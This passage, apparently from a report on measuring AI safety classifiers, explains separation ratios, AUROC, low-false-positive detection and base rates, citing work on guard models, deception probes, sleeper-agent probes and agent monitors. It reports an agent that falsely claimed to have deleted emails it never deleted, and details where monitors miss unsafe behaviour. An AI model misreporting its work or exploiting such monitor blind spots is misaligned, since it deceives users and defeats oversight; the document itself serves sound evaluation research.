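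The results on XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe texts that are easy to confuse, resemble the worked example. With reasoning, the classifier caught 97.4% of unsafe responses at the default threshold, but only 2.6% at an FPR of 5% and none at an FPR of 1%. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at an FPR of 1%. Reasoning also lowered accuracy on this benchmark from 95.7% to 84.8%, so the average gain in accuracy doesn't apply to every kind of text.

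All eight models without fine-tuning also had a lower TPR at 1% FPR when they reasoned. The drop was about 24 percentage points for QwQ-32B and K2-Think but only about 2 for Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B increased its drop from 2 points to 26, so the size of the drop also depends on how the classifier was trained. With reasoning, six of the eight models became more accurate, mostly by less than 3 points, and two became less accurate.

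To find out where the extreme scores come from, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the score. In one case, a harmless prompt's score rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned toward the wrong verdict. Average scores rose similarly across all the safe examples that the models ended up flagging. Selection explains some of that rise, because a safe example only counts as a false alarm if its final score is high. But the team's plots of the full score distributions also show more examples at the extremes when the models reason.

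Reasoning can reduce false alarms but make the remaining ones harder to remove. Without reasoning, the untuned Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and introduced 63 new false alarms, leaving 453.

*Reasoning's Razor* doesn't report separation ratios, so the comparison here is inferred. If the fine-tuned classifier's scores with reasoning were all exactly 0 or 1, its separation ratio would be its TPR at the default threshold divided by its FPR, or 76.9% / 15.3%, which is about 5. Without reasoning, more of its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7. If all of them had, the ratio would have been at most 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. The classifier therefore probably had a larger ratio with reasoning, even though it caught only a third as much unsafe text that way at an FPR of 1%.

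Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 doesn't avoid the problem. For QwQ-32B without reasoning, stated confidence gave an average TPR of 10.0% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 30.6% for the probability of the verdict word. With stated confidence, the TPR was zero at that FPR on five of the nine safety tests. The two scores still ranked examples similarly overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. Chegini and colleagues suggest that stated confidences are too coarse for fine adjustments to the threshold.

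Reasoning doesn't always hurt at strict thresholds. The team also tested whether models could detect answers that a source document didn't support. On a set of COVID-19 questions, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at an FPR of 1% with reasoning and only 26.6% without. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged just 2.4% of supported answers at the default threshold, so there were few confident false alarms to reduce its TPR at the stricter one. Averaging the scores from the two conditions raised the TPR to 79.2%. Averaging was less useful on the safety tests, where it did slightly better than direct classification for three of the five models with published results and worse for the other two.

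Two 2026 papers by the same researcher found similar collapses in other guard models. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared LeanGuard, a small classifier that doesn't reason, with a guard model that does. Their average F1 scores were within a point of each other, but at an FPR of 1% the reasoning model caught 10.1% of unsafe examples and LeanGuard caught 44.8%. Rescaling the reasoning model's scores could not close this gap, because TPR at a fixed FPR depends only on how the scores rank the examples.

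The models in that comparison have different architectures, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Na trained one Llama model both with and without reasoning, and the two versions had almost identical F1 scores (81.35 and 81.42). But the paper doesn't report their TPR at a strict FPR, which would isolate the effect of reasoning.

The follow-up, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), tested a reasoning guard model that reads images as well as text. It found that 99.8% of the model's scores were at 0 or 1, and that at an FPR of 1% the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. The reasoning models in both papers date from 2025 and have between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Much larger models now monitor AI agents, and these results don't show whether the larger models' scores are as polarised.

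Guard models that give a verdict without reasoning can also make very confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* measures an "overconfident error rate", the share of all test examples that a guard model misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one such model, ranked examples well overall but had a much higher overconfident error rate than the paper's own model. This rate is useful alongside a separation figure because it counts the atypical examples directly.

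### When a large ratio does mean few errors

A large separation ratio is still evidence of a signal. If a classifier's scores were unrelated to safety, the two means would be about equal in a large enough test, and the ratio would be close to 1. Pepe and colleagues make a similar point about odds ratios. A marker that triples the risk of a disease can identify a group worth targeting for prevention, even if it poorly predicts which individuals will become ill. An operator could likewise use weak scores to decide which transcripts people should review first.

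A large separation ratio may come from very few examples. Suppose every safe example and 99% of unsafe examples score 0.0001, and the other 1% of unsafe examples score 0.9. The ratio is 91, but the classifier misses at least 99% of unsafe examples unless its threshold is low enough to flag everything.

That classifier raises no false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, which is partly a consequence of its large ratio. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the unsafe mean can't exceed 1, so the safe mean can't exceed 1 divided by the ratio. A low safe mean leaves room for only a few high-scoring safe examples:

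FPR ≤ 1 / (separation ratio × threshold)

At a threshold of 0.5, a ratio of 27 limits the false positive rate to 7.4%, and a ratio of 200 limits it to 1%. These limits hold only for the examples in the test, and they don't apply to scores on an unbounded scale, such as differences between logits. A large ratio is still compatible with almost any miss rate.

A large ratio implies few errors of both kinds when the spread of scores within each class is also small compared with the gap between the means. Suppose the means are 0.02 and 0.54, as in the worked example, but each class has a standard deviation of only 0.05. A threshold of 0.28 is then 5.2 standard deviations from both means. At most 1 / (1 + k²) of any distribution, whatever its shape, lies k or more standard deviations above its mean, and the same limit applies below the mean. The miss rate and the FPR are therefore each at most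 3.6%.

If we also know that both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same standard deviation, the number of standard deviations between the means determines the TPR at every FPR. Hingorani uses this to convert gaps into detection rates: at an FPR of 5%, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations gives a TPR of 11%, and a gap of 2.5 gives 80%. Unlike polygenic risk scores, polarised guard-model scores do not fit this pattern.

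The classifier in the worked example has standard deviations of 0.13 for safe examples and 0.44 for unsafe ones. A threshold of 0.28 is only 0.6 standard deviations below the mean for unsafe examples, so the means and standard deviations allow a miss rate of up to 74%. Reporting both standard deviations beside the ratio of 27 would make it look much less reassuring.

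## AUROC and detection at low false-positive rates

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It depends only on how a classifier ranks examples, so a change of units or a few extreme scores can't distort it as they distort a separation ratio. But a classifier can have an AUROC close to 1 and still miss most unsafe examples at any false-positive rate its operator would accept.

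### From nine scores to a curve

Suppose a classifier scores four unsafe examples at 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and five safe examples at 0.85, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Lowering the threshold past one score at a time produces these operating points.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 75% | 20% |
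| 0.40 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots these points with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, and straight lines join them. Each unsafe example moves the curve up and each safe example moves it right. At 0.40, where one of each has the same score, the curve moves diagonally. The area under it is:

0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.825

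Counting pairs gives the same number. Four unsafe and five safe examples make 20 pairs. The unsafe example scores higher in 16 of them, and one pair is a tie, which counts as half, so the total is 16.5 out of 20, or 0.825. In general:

AUROC = P(unsafe score > safe score) + ½ × P(unsafe score = safe score)

AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random unsafe example above a random safe one. A classifier whose scores are unrelated to safety has an AUROC of about 0.5, and one that ranks every unsafe example above every safe one has an AUROC of 1. A value well below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank safe examples above unsafe ones.

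Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change how any pair compares. Converting the nine scores to log-odds, squaring them or replacing each with its rank would still give an AUROC of 0.825.

### An average over every false-positive rate

The ROC curve is one unit wide, so the area under it equals its average height. AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, with equal weight on each. Half the weight falls on FPRs above 50%, where the classifier would flag most harmless traffic. FPRs below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight.

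Two classifiers can both have an AUROC of 0.99 and still perform very differently at low false-positive rates. In an extreme case, one catches no unsafe examples until the false-positive rate reaches 1% and then catches all of them, while the other catches 98% of unsafe examples with no false positives and ranks the remaining 2% no better than chance.

AUROC does put a limit on errors. At any threshold, each missed unsafe example scores lower than each safe example that the classifier flags, so every such pair is in the wrong order. The share of pairs in the wrong order can't exceed 1 − AUROC, which gives:

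miss rate × FPR ≤ 1 − AUROC

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.999 misses at most 10% of positives. With an AUROC of 0.995 it could miss up to half of them, and with an AUROC of 0.99 it could miss them all.

### The equal-variance normal model

Many classifiers do better than this worst case. Statisticians often predict a typical TPR from an AUROC by assuming that the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If the scores are scaled so that the safe mean is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the unsafe mean is Cohen's d.

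1. Subtract the score of a random safe example from that of a random unsafe one. The difference has a normal distribution with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2.
2. The unsafe example outscores the safe one when this difference is positive, which has probability Φ(d/√2). This is the AUROC.
3. To allow a given FPR, place the threshold z standard deviations above the safe mean, where z is 2.326 for an FPR of 1% and 3.090 for 0.1%.
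4. The threshold lies z − d standard deviations above the unsafe mean, so the share of unsafe examples above it is Φ(d − z). This is the TPR.

| Cohen's d | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |

Under this model, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.92 misses nearly two-thirds of unsafe examples at an FPR of 1%. Small differences in AUROC matter more as it approaches 1. For example, an increase from 0.983 to 0.998 raises the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 46% to 82%. Catching 95% of unsafe examples at that FPR would take a d of about 4.7 and an AUROC of 0.9996, which rounds to 1.00 at two decimal places.

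The conversion depends heavily on assuming equal spread. The three classifiers below all have bell-shaped scores and an AUROC of 0.983, but their unsafe scores differ in spread.

| Standard deviation of unsafe scores | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Half that of safe scores | 54% | 8% |
| Equal to that of safe scores | 75% | 46% |
| Twice that of safe scores | 89% | 80% |

When safe scores vary more than unsafe scores, their upper tail extends further into the range of unsafe scores, and a threshold with a low false-positive rate has to sit above that tail. Many unsafe scores lie far above every safe score when the unsafe scores vary more.

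A few outliers can do even more damage, as in the earlier worked example, where 2% of safe examples scored higher than every unsafe one. If the same were true of the classifier with a d of 3, its AUROC would fall only from 0.983 to 0.963, but its TPR at an FPR of 1% would fall from 75% to zero.

Chegini and colleagues' results on reasoning fit this pattern. Under the normal model, the AUROCs of their fine-tuned classifier imply TPRs at 1% FPR of about 26% without reasoning and 20% with it. The measured drop was much larger, from 40.0% to 13.8%. The comparison is rough because these figures are averages over nine benchmarks, which needn't follow the model even if each benchmark does.

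### Probes with a high AUROC

The benchmark *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and put them under pressure, such as a notice from a supposed authority or a tool that returned errors. A language model then compared each agent's report to the user with the record of what the agent had done. One agent ran out of search queries and deleted nothing, but told the user it had deleted every eligible email thread.

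The researchers trained probes to detect such reports. They replayed the transcripts through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations, so the probes had no access to the internals of the agent that wrote the report. The table shows results for trajectories (complete task runs) by Gemini agents. The first probe detects false claims, and the combined detector also covers concealment and evasive wording.

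| | False claims | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive trajectories | 37 | 39 |
| Other trajectories | 295 | 293 |
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| TPR at 2% FPR | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 100% | 74.4% |

The probe for false claims, with an AUROC of 0.979, caught 7 of 37 positive trajectories (19%) at the strictest threshold, 21 (57%) at the next and all 37 at the loosest. Under the normal model, the rates would be 71%, 79% and 89%. The real curve is much steeper, so a small change in the tolerable FPR turns a poor detector into a very good one. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 37 positive trajectories.

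The table also reports TPR per trajectory but FPR per neutral turn, and a trajectory has many turns. If a trajectory had 16 neutral turns (the benchmark's average length) and each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of harmless trajectories would have at least one. The real share was probably lower. At the strictest threshold, the probe missed 81% of deceptive trajectories. If the AUROC of 0.979 and the TPR were calculated from the same trajectory scores, the limit on miss rate × FPR implies that the probe flagged at most about 3% of harmless trajectories at that threshold. In that case, the false alarms must have been concentrated in a few trajectories.

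*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports similar contrasts, but they are weaker evidence about AUROC than they first appear. One monitor, which combined a probe with text features, detected high-stakes user requests with an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them at a threshold meant to keep the FPR below 5%. The threshold was much stricter than needed, and the monitor flagged only 0.7% of the other requests. The normal model predicts a TPR of about 48% at that FPR, so the monitor did better than its AUROC would suggest.

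Gao's most striking result has the same explanation, at least in part. A probe for detecting agents that obey injected instructions had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. With the threshold again set for an FPR of at most 5%, it caught none of 38 cases, where a case is a set of ten attempts at one task. It also raised no false alarms on the 75 cases with safe attempts, so the threshold was too high for the test data. An operator therefore can't infer the performance of a chosen threshold from AUROC, but this result leaves open how many cases the probe would have caught at an actual FPR of 5%.

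AUROC can also understate the difference between two good classifiers. *Telling FIBS* compares probes with language models that monitor an agent's visible actions. Its main test uses SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which researchers instruct an agent to pursue a hidden side task. On these tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. In the normal model, this difference of 0.01 would mean a TPR of 79% for the probe and 69% for the monitor at an FPR of 1%.

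The measured gap was wider for one agent, Qwen3.5-397B. At an FPR of 1%, a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps the agent took after the side task had begun than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the same test data they used to measure its TPR, which makes the TPRs optimistic but treats both detectors alike.

### Measuring the low end of the curve

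The advice to report detection at low FPRs came to AI safety from privacy research. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) noted that researchers usually judged these attacks by accuracy or AUROC. They argued that such averages don't show whether an attack can confidently identify anyone whose data was in the training set.

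They illustrated the problem with a simple attack that labels an example as training data if the model's error on it is low. On a standard image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time when half of the examples were members. But among the 1% of examples with the lowest error, where membership should have been most likely, it was right only 48% of the time. Its TPR was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and zero at an FPR of 0.1%. The attack was good at identifying examples that were not in the training data.

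The opposite case is an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its AUROC is barely above 0.5, but it breaches the privacy of the people it identifies. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes and, as an optional summary, reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Privacy researchers still follow this advice. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, treats the full AUROC as supplementary to measures at low FPRs.

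Anthropic's 2024 post *probes catch sleeper agents* covered the detection of "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. It reported AUROCs above 99% for linear probes built from generic pairs of statements, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model is doing something dangerous. The LessWrong post *PSA*, by a writer with a background in privacy research, responded that AUROCs so close to 1 make it hard to compare classifiers. Anthropic's graphs enlarged the region of FPRs from 0% to 5%, but the writer could only estimate the TPR at a 1% FPR from them and could not read it at 0.1%.

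*PSA* asked alignment researchers to report the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot ROC curves with both axes logarithmic. A researcher who worked on the sleeper-agent probes agreed and replied with a new plot and a table of those true-positive rates.

The case for this advice is somewhat different in safety. An attack on privacy succeeds if it exposes a few people, even if it misses almost everyone else. A safety classifier that catches only 0.1% of unsafe requests is nearly useless as a filter, even if it catches those with certainty. Operators need a low FPR because they screen large amounts of harmless traffic, but they also need a high TPR.

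That difference affects which plot is best. A logarithmic FPR axis helps in both fields because it gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 1% to 10%. A logarithmic TPR axis helps to compare attacks that succeed on 0.1% or 1% of members, but it squeezes together the high TPRs that safety researchers hope for. On an axis from 0.1% to 100%, TPRs of 90% and 99% are only about 1% of the axis length apart, although a classifier with a 90% TPR misses ten times as many unsafe examples as one with a 99% TPR. A logarithmic FPR axis with a linear TPR axis shows this gap much better.

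A TPR at a fixed FPR is the easiest of these figures to use because it is the share of unsafe material the classifier catches at a false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate. At a low FPR, however, the threshold depends on very few safe examples. With 1,000 safe examples, an FPR of 0.1% allows one false alarm, so the second-highest safe score limits how low the threshold can go. Replacing one or two safe examples could change the TPR considerably.

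Partial AUROC reduces this noise by averaging the TPR over a range of low FPRs. It is the area under the ROC curve up to a maximum FPR, such as 10%. The raw area can't exceed that maximum, so some researchers divide by it to get the average TPR in the range. Readers need to know the range and the scaling before they can compare two values.

Partial AUROC and full AUROC can rank classifiers differently. Gao took a probe that predicts whether a Llama model will refuse a request and retrained it to maximise the partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10%. The full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold intended to keep the FPR at or below 10%, the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the measured FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Selecting by full AUROC would therefore have kept the probe that performed worse at that threshold. The experiment was exploratory, since Gao had already seen the test results.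 The same approach also failed for an FPR limit of 5%, where the TPR fell from 71.9% to 57.4%.

Ordinary partial AUROC still puts most of its weight on the upper end of its FPR range. If the range is 0.1% to 10%, FPRs below 1% make up only 9% of it. In their study of low-compute classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues instead used what they call log-space AUROC, which measures the TPR at logarithmically spaced FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, so that FPRs below 1% count for half. They chose it because ordinary AUROC is unreliable at low FPRs and they found the TPR at a single FPR "too noisy".

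If log-space AUROC is scaled to give an average TPR, its values can be much lower than those of ordinary AUROC. Random guessing scores about 0.02 instead of 0.5. In the equal-variance normal model, classifiers with ordinary AUROCs of 0.92, 0.983 and 0.998 have log-space values of about 0.40, 0.74 and 0.94.

Cunningham and colleagues used log-space AUROC to compare ways of detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons, testing on about 6,500 harmful prompts. Retraining only the last layer of a large model worked about as well as a separate classifier that adds about 25% to the compute used. Their running-average probe scored between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9%. When either method was used as a first filter before the most compute-intensive classifier, it cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in log-space AUROC.

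These rankings depend on the chosen FPR range. Including FPRs up to 10% was reasonable because the harmless test prompts included many borderline ones, on which the team expected a much higher FPR than on typical traffic. On ordinary requests, a 10% FPR would be far too high for a classifier that blocks what it flags. The log-space average is useful for comparing many designs on one test set, but an operator choosing a threshold still needs the TPR at a specific FPR. Some researchers plot precision against TPR instead, but that curve also depends on how common unsafe examples are.

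### Using AUROC to find a signal

Full AUROC is useful for testing whether a score carries any information about safety, before anyone sets a threshold. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) use it this way in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, where they trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others to learn how the type of lie affects what a probe can detect. They chose AUROC because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and they state that real lie detectors would need strict limits on FPR, which they leave to future work.

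Their results show what AUROC adds to a TPR at a default threshold. In one test, a language model answered multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, and some of its answers contradicted knowledge it had demonstrated. Two lie-detection probes had the same AUROC of 0.64, but at a threshold of 0.5 one caught 96% of the lies and the other 39%. A third had an AUROC of 0.62 and caught none. The three probes ranked the answers about equally well, and most of the difference in TPR came from where their scores fell relative to 0.5.

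In another test, the model falsely denied knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. Most probes detected almost none of these lies at the default threshold. Their AUROCs were mostly between 0.12 and 0.19, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores, which means they had a strong signal but usually scored honest answers higher than lies. The detection rate alone could not distinguish this reversed signal from no signal.

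This kind of AUROC describes one trained probe and can badly underestimate the information in the activations. Moustafa and colleagues checked this by training new probes on half of each test collection and testing them on the other half. On the false denials, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.95 at the two layers tested.

The new probes used a technique from a 2025 study of deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. After the model responds, the researcher appends the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in the answer "No", and applies the probe to the activations at that point. Moustafa and colleagues write that the 2025 study reported near-perfect separation of deceptive responses from control responses with this method. When they trained such a probe on their own collection of lies, its AUROC on the four test collections ranged from 0.12 to 0.55. The two teams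 used different models, training data and lies, so the results don't contradict each other.

*Telling FIBS* builds on the same technique. After each of an agent's actions, the researchers append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "Yes" and then "No", and use the difference between the two probe scores, which cancels any shift the surrounding text causes in both. They trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts instead of 1,000, and AUROC on SHADE-Arena was still rising with more data at that point.

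## Class balance and the rarity of unsafe behaviour

Developers often test a safety classifier on a set in which about half the examples are unsafe. In real traffic the share may be one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Even with the same TPR and FPR in both settings, a classifier can be right almost every time it flags an example in the test and wrong most of the time it flags one in real traffic.

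### From error rates to precision

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all examples in a population that are unsafe. Together with the TPR and FPR, it determines precision, the share of flags that are correct. The formula takes three steps, writing π for prevalence and N for the number of examples:

1. There are π × N unsafe examples, and the classifier flags TPR × π × N of them.
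2. There are (1 − π) × N safe examples, and the classifier flags FPR × (1 − π) × N of them.
3. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the total. N cancels out.

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which converts the TPR, the probability that an unsafe example is flagged, into the probability that a flagged example is unsafe.

The hypothetical classifier from the first section has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% at a threshold of 0.5. Its precision is 99% on a balanced test set, but falls to 8.7% if 1 transcript in 1,000 is unsafe and 0.9% if 1 in 10,000 is. At the 1 in 10,000 rate, a million transcripts include 100 unsafe ones, and the classifier raises 95 true flags and 9,999 false ones.

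Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged example is unsafe = odds in the population × (TPR / FPR)

For this classifier, TPR / FPR is 95. On a balanced test, a flag raises the odds that an example is unsafe from 1:1 to 95:1, but at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 it raises them from 1:9,999 to only 95:9,999. TPR / FPR is also the separation ratio of a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, so even when that ratio is 95, flags can be wrong 99 times out of 100.

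Catching more unsafe transcripts would hardly improve precision, which would still be only 1% with a TPR of 100%. To reach a precision of 50% at this prevalence, the classifier could raise no more than 95 false flags in 999,900 safe transcripts, an FPR of about 0.01%.

### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore prevalence when they judge what a positive result means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gave an early account of how this fallacy applies to alarms. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

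Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are intrusive. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusive records at the same FPR, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%, so the FPR matters much more than the TPR here.

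Grouping every ten records into one event gives 100,000 events a day. An FPR of 1 in 1,000 then produces about 100 false alarms daily and at most two real ones. A security officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expects that the officer would soon learn to ignore them. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because he had no experiments on computer security to draw on. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

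The share of unflagged examples that are safe is almost always high when unsafe behaviour is rare. If 1 transcript in 10,000 is unsafe, this share is 99.9995% for the hypothetical classifier and 99.99% for a classifier that never flags anything.

### How rare flagged behaviour is

Published rates from chatbot traffic are low enough that precision is low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for conversations in which a chatbot may distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. It estimates that severe forms of each problem occur in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. It found signs that the harm had actually occurred in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018%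 for actions.

*Who's in Charge?* estimates that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. A classifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% would catch about 72,000 of these but also raise nearly a million false flags, so its precision would be 6.7%.

These figures concern users' distress and how conversations affect them. Sabotage by an AI agent and requests for help with weapons may be much rarer. Cunningham and colleagues, whose classifiers screen for requests about biological weapons, assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible share of real traffic.

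Prevalence depends on what counts as one example. OpenAI's estimate is seven times higher for users than for messages, because a user who sends many messages counts if just one of them shows such signs. The FPR also changes with the unit, so combining a per-message FPR with a per-user prevalence would give a meaningless value for precision.

Prevalence also varies within a single product. *Who's in Charge?* finds that software development and similar technical topics account for about 40% of conversations but very little of the risk it studies. Even if a classifier had the same TPR and FPR on every topic, its flags on programming conversations would be wrong far more often than its flags on riskier topics.

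Very low prevalence is hard to measure, as OpenAI acknowledges. Counting flags doesn't work, because the hypothetical classifier flags 1.01% of transcripts when only 0.01% are unsafe. The standard correction is:

prevalence = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the exact error rates, this gives the right answer. But if the developer believes the FPR is 0.99% instead of 1%, the estimate doubles to 0.02%, and if they believe it is 1.01%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. A confidence interval that reflects only the number of conversations sampled doesn't cover this kind of error, however narrow the interval is.

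### Metrics that change with class balance

TPR and the miss rate depend only on unsafe examples, and FPR depends only on safe ones, so adding more safe examples of the same kinds changes none of them. It also doesn't change AUROC, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic or the separation ratio, which compare the two classes without regard to their sizes. All of these figures can still change if real traffic contains different kinds of examples.

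Accuracy, precision and F1 mix the two classes, so they change with prevalence even when the kinds of example stay the same. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

Here is how these metrics change for the hypothetical classifier, whose TPR and FPR stay at 95% and 1%.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
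|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.97 | 97.0% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.93 | 98.6% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.65 | 98.96% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.16 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.02 | 99.0% | 99.99% |

As unsafe transcripts become rarer, the classifier's precision falls sharply but its accuracy rises, because most of the examples are safe ones that it usually classifies correctly. At a prevalence of 1 in 100 or lower, a classifier that flags nothing is more accurate than this one, even though it catches no unsafe transcripts.

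Accuracy stays constant as the class balance changes only if the classifier is equally good on both classes. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example in which accuracy is 0.6 on both a balanced and an imbalanced dataset, because the classifier gets 60% of positives and 60% of negatives right. Its precision falls from 0.6 on the balanced dataset to 0.33 on the imbalanced one.

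Many guard-model papers report F1, and benchmarks differ in how much of their content is unsafe. A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced benchmark and 0.89 on one where 80% of examples are unsafe. An F1 of 0.85 would be a respectable result on the balanced benchmark but worse than flagging everything on the other. Averaging F1 over several benchmarks hides this difference.

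Cohen's d can also change with class balance, because the usual formula for the pooled standard deviation gives the larger class more weight. In the earlier worked example, d was 1.6 on a balanced test. On a test where 1 example in 1,000 is unsafe, d would rise to 3.9 because the safe scores vary much less than the unsafe ones, but the classifier would still catch no unsafe examples at an FPR of 1%.

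A reader who knows the TPR, the precision and the balance of a test set can calculate the FPR, and then the precision at any other prevalence. A medical imaging competition provides a check on this method. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect early tumours in images of the oesophagus. The winning system had an AUROC of 0.920. At a threshold that caught 90% of tumour images, its precision was 32% on the full test set, where about 12% of images showed a tumour.

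Those figures imply that the system flagged about 27% of healthy images. The organisers expected 100 healthy images for every tumour image in practice, and at that ratio Bayes' rule gives a precision of 3.3%. When they resampled the test images to match, they measured a median precision of 3.5% for the system, and no team reached 4%.

### The dispute over precision–recall curves

A precision–recall curve plots precision against TPR (recall) as the threshold moves. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. A common estimate of that area is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values calculated with the threshold set at each unsafe example's score in turn.

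In the nine-score example from the previous section, the precisions at the four unsafe scores were 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 2/3, so average precision was 0.77. If the test set held 100 copies of each safe example, average precision would fall to 0.27, but AUROC would stay at 0.825. Random scores give an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence of unsafe examples, so average precision has no fixed baseline like AUROC's 0.5.

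Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, argued that ROC curves can look too optimistic when negatives greatly outnumber positives, because a large increase in false positives then barely changes the false positive rate but sharply lowers precision. In their example, two cancer-detection algorithms looked similar and nearly ideal on an ROC plot, but on a precision–recall plot one was clearly better and both had a lot of room for improvement.

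Saito and Rehmsmeier made a similar case with simulations and gene-finding software. In one simulation, a classifier found 500 of 1,000 positives and wrongly flagged 160 of 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, the same point on the ROC curve gave 1,600 false positives, and precision fell from about 76% to 24%. They also tested five programs for finding microRNA genes on worm DNA, where 111 of 13,555 candidates were real. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an area under the precision–recall curve of only 0.054, though this was still several times the 0.008 expected from random scores.

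Critics agree that precision matters but reject the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is generally a better metric than AUROC for imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better, 167 of them without a citation. The others most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at the curve but never said that its area was a better metric than AUROC.

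McDermott and colleagues proved that AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve weight errors differently. Suppose a classifier ranks a safe example just above an unsafe one, and a developer swaps them. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair sits in the ranking, while the area under the precision–recall curve rises more if the pair is near the top. The choice between the metrics should therefore depend on which errors matter in use, not on class imbalance alone.

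An example by Davis and Goadrich shows how much the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve can differ. On a set of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier ranked just over half of the positives very high and the rest poorly. Another had no such cluster at the top but ranked the positives better overall.

| | AUROC | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
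| Half of positives ranked very high | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Better ranking overall | 0.875 | 0.038 |

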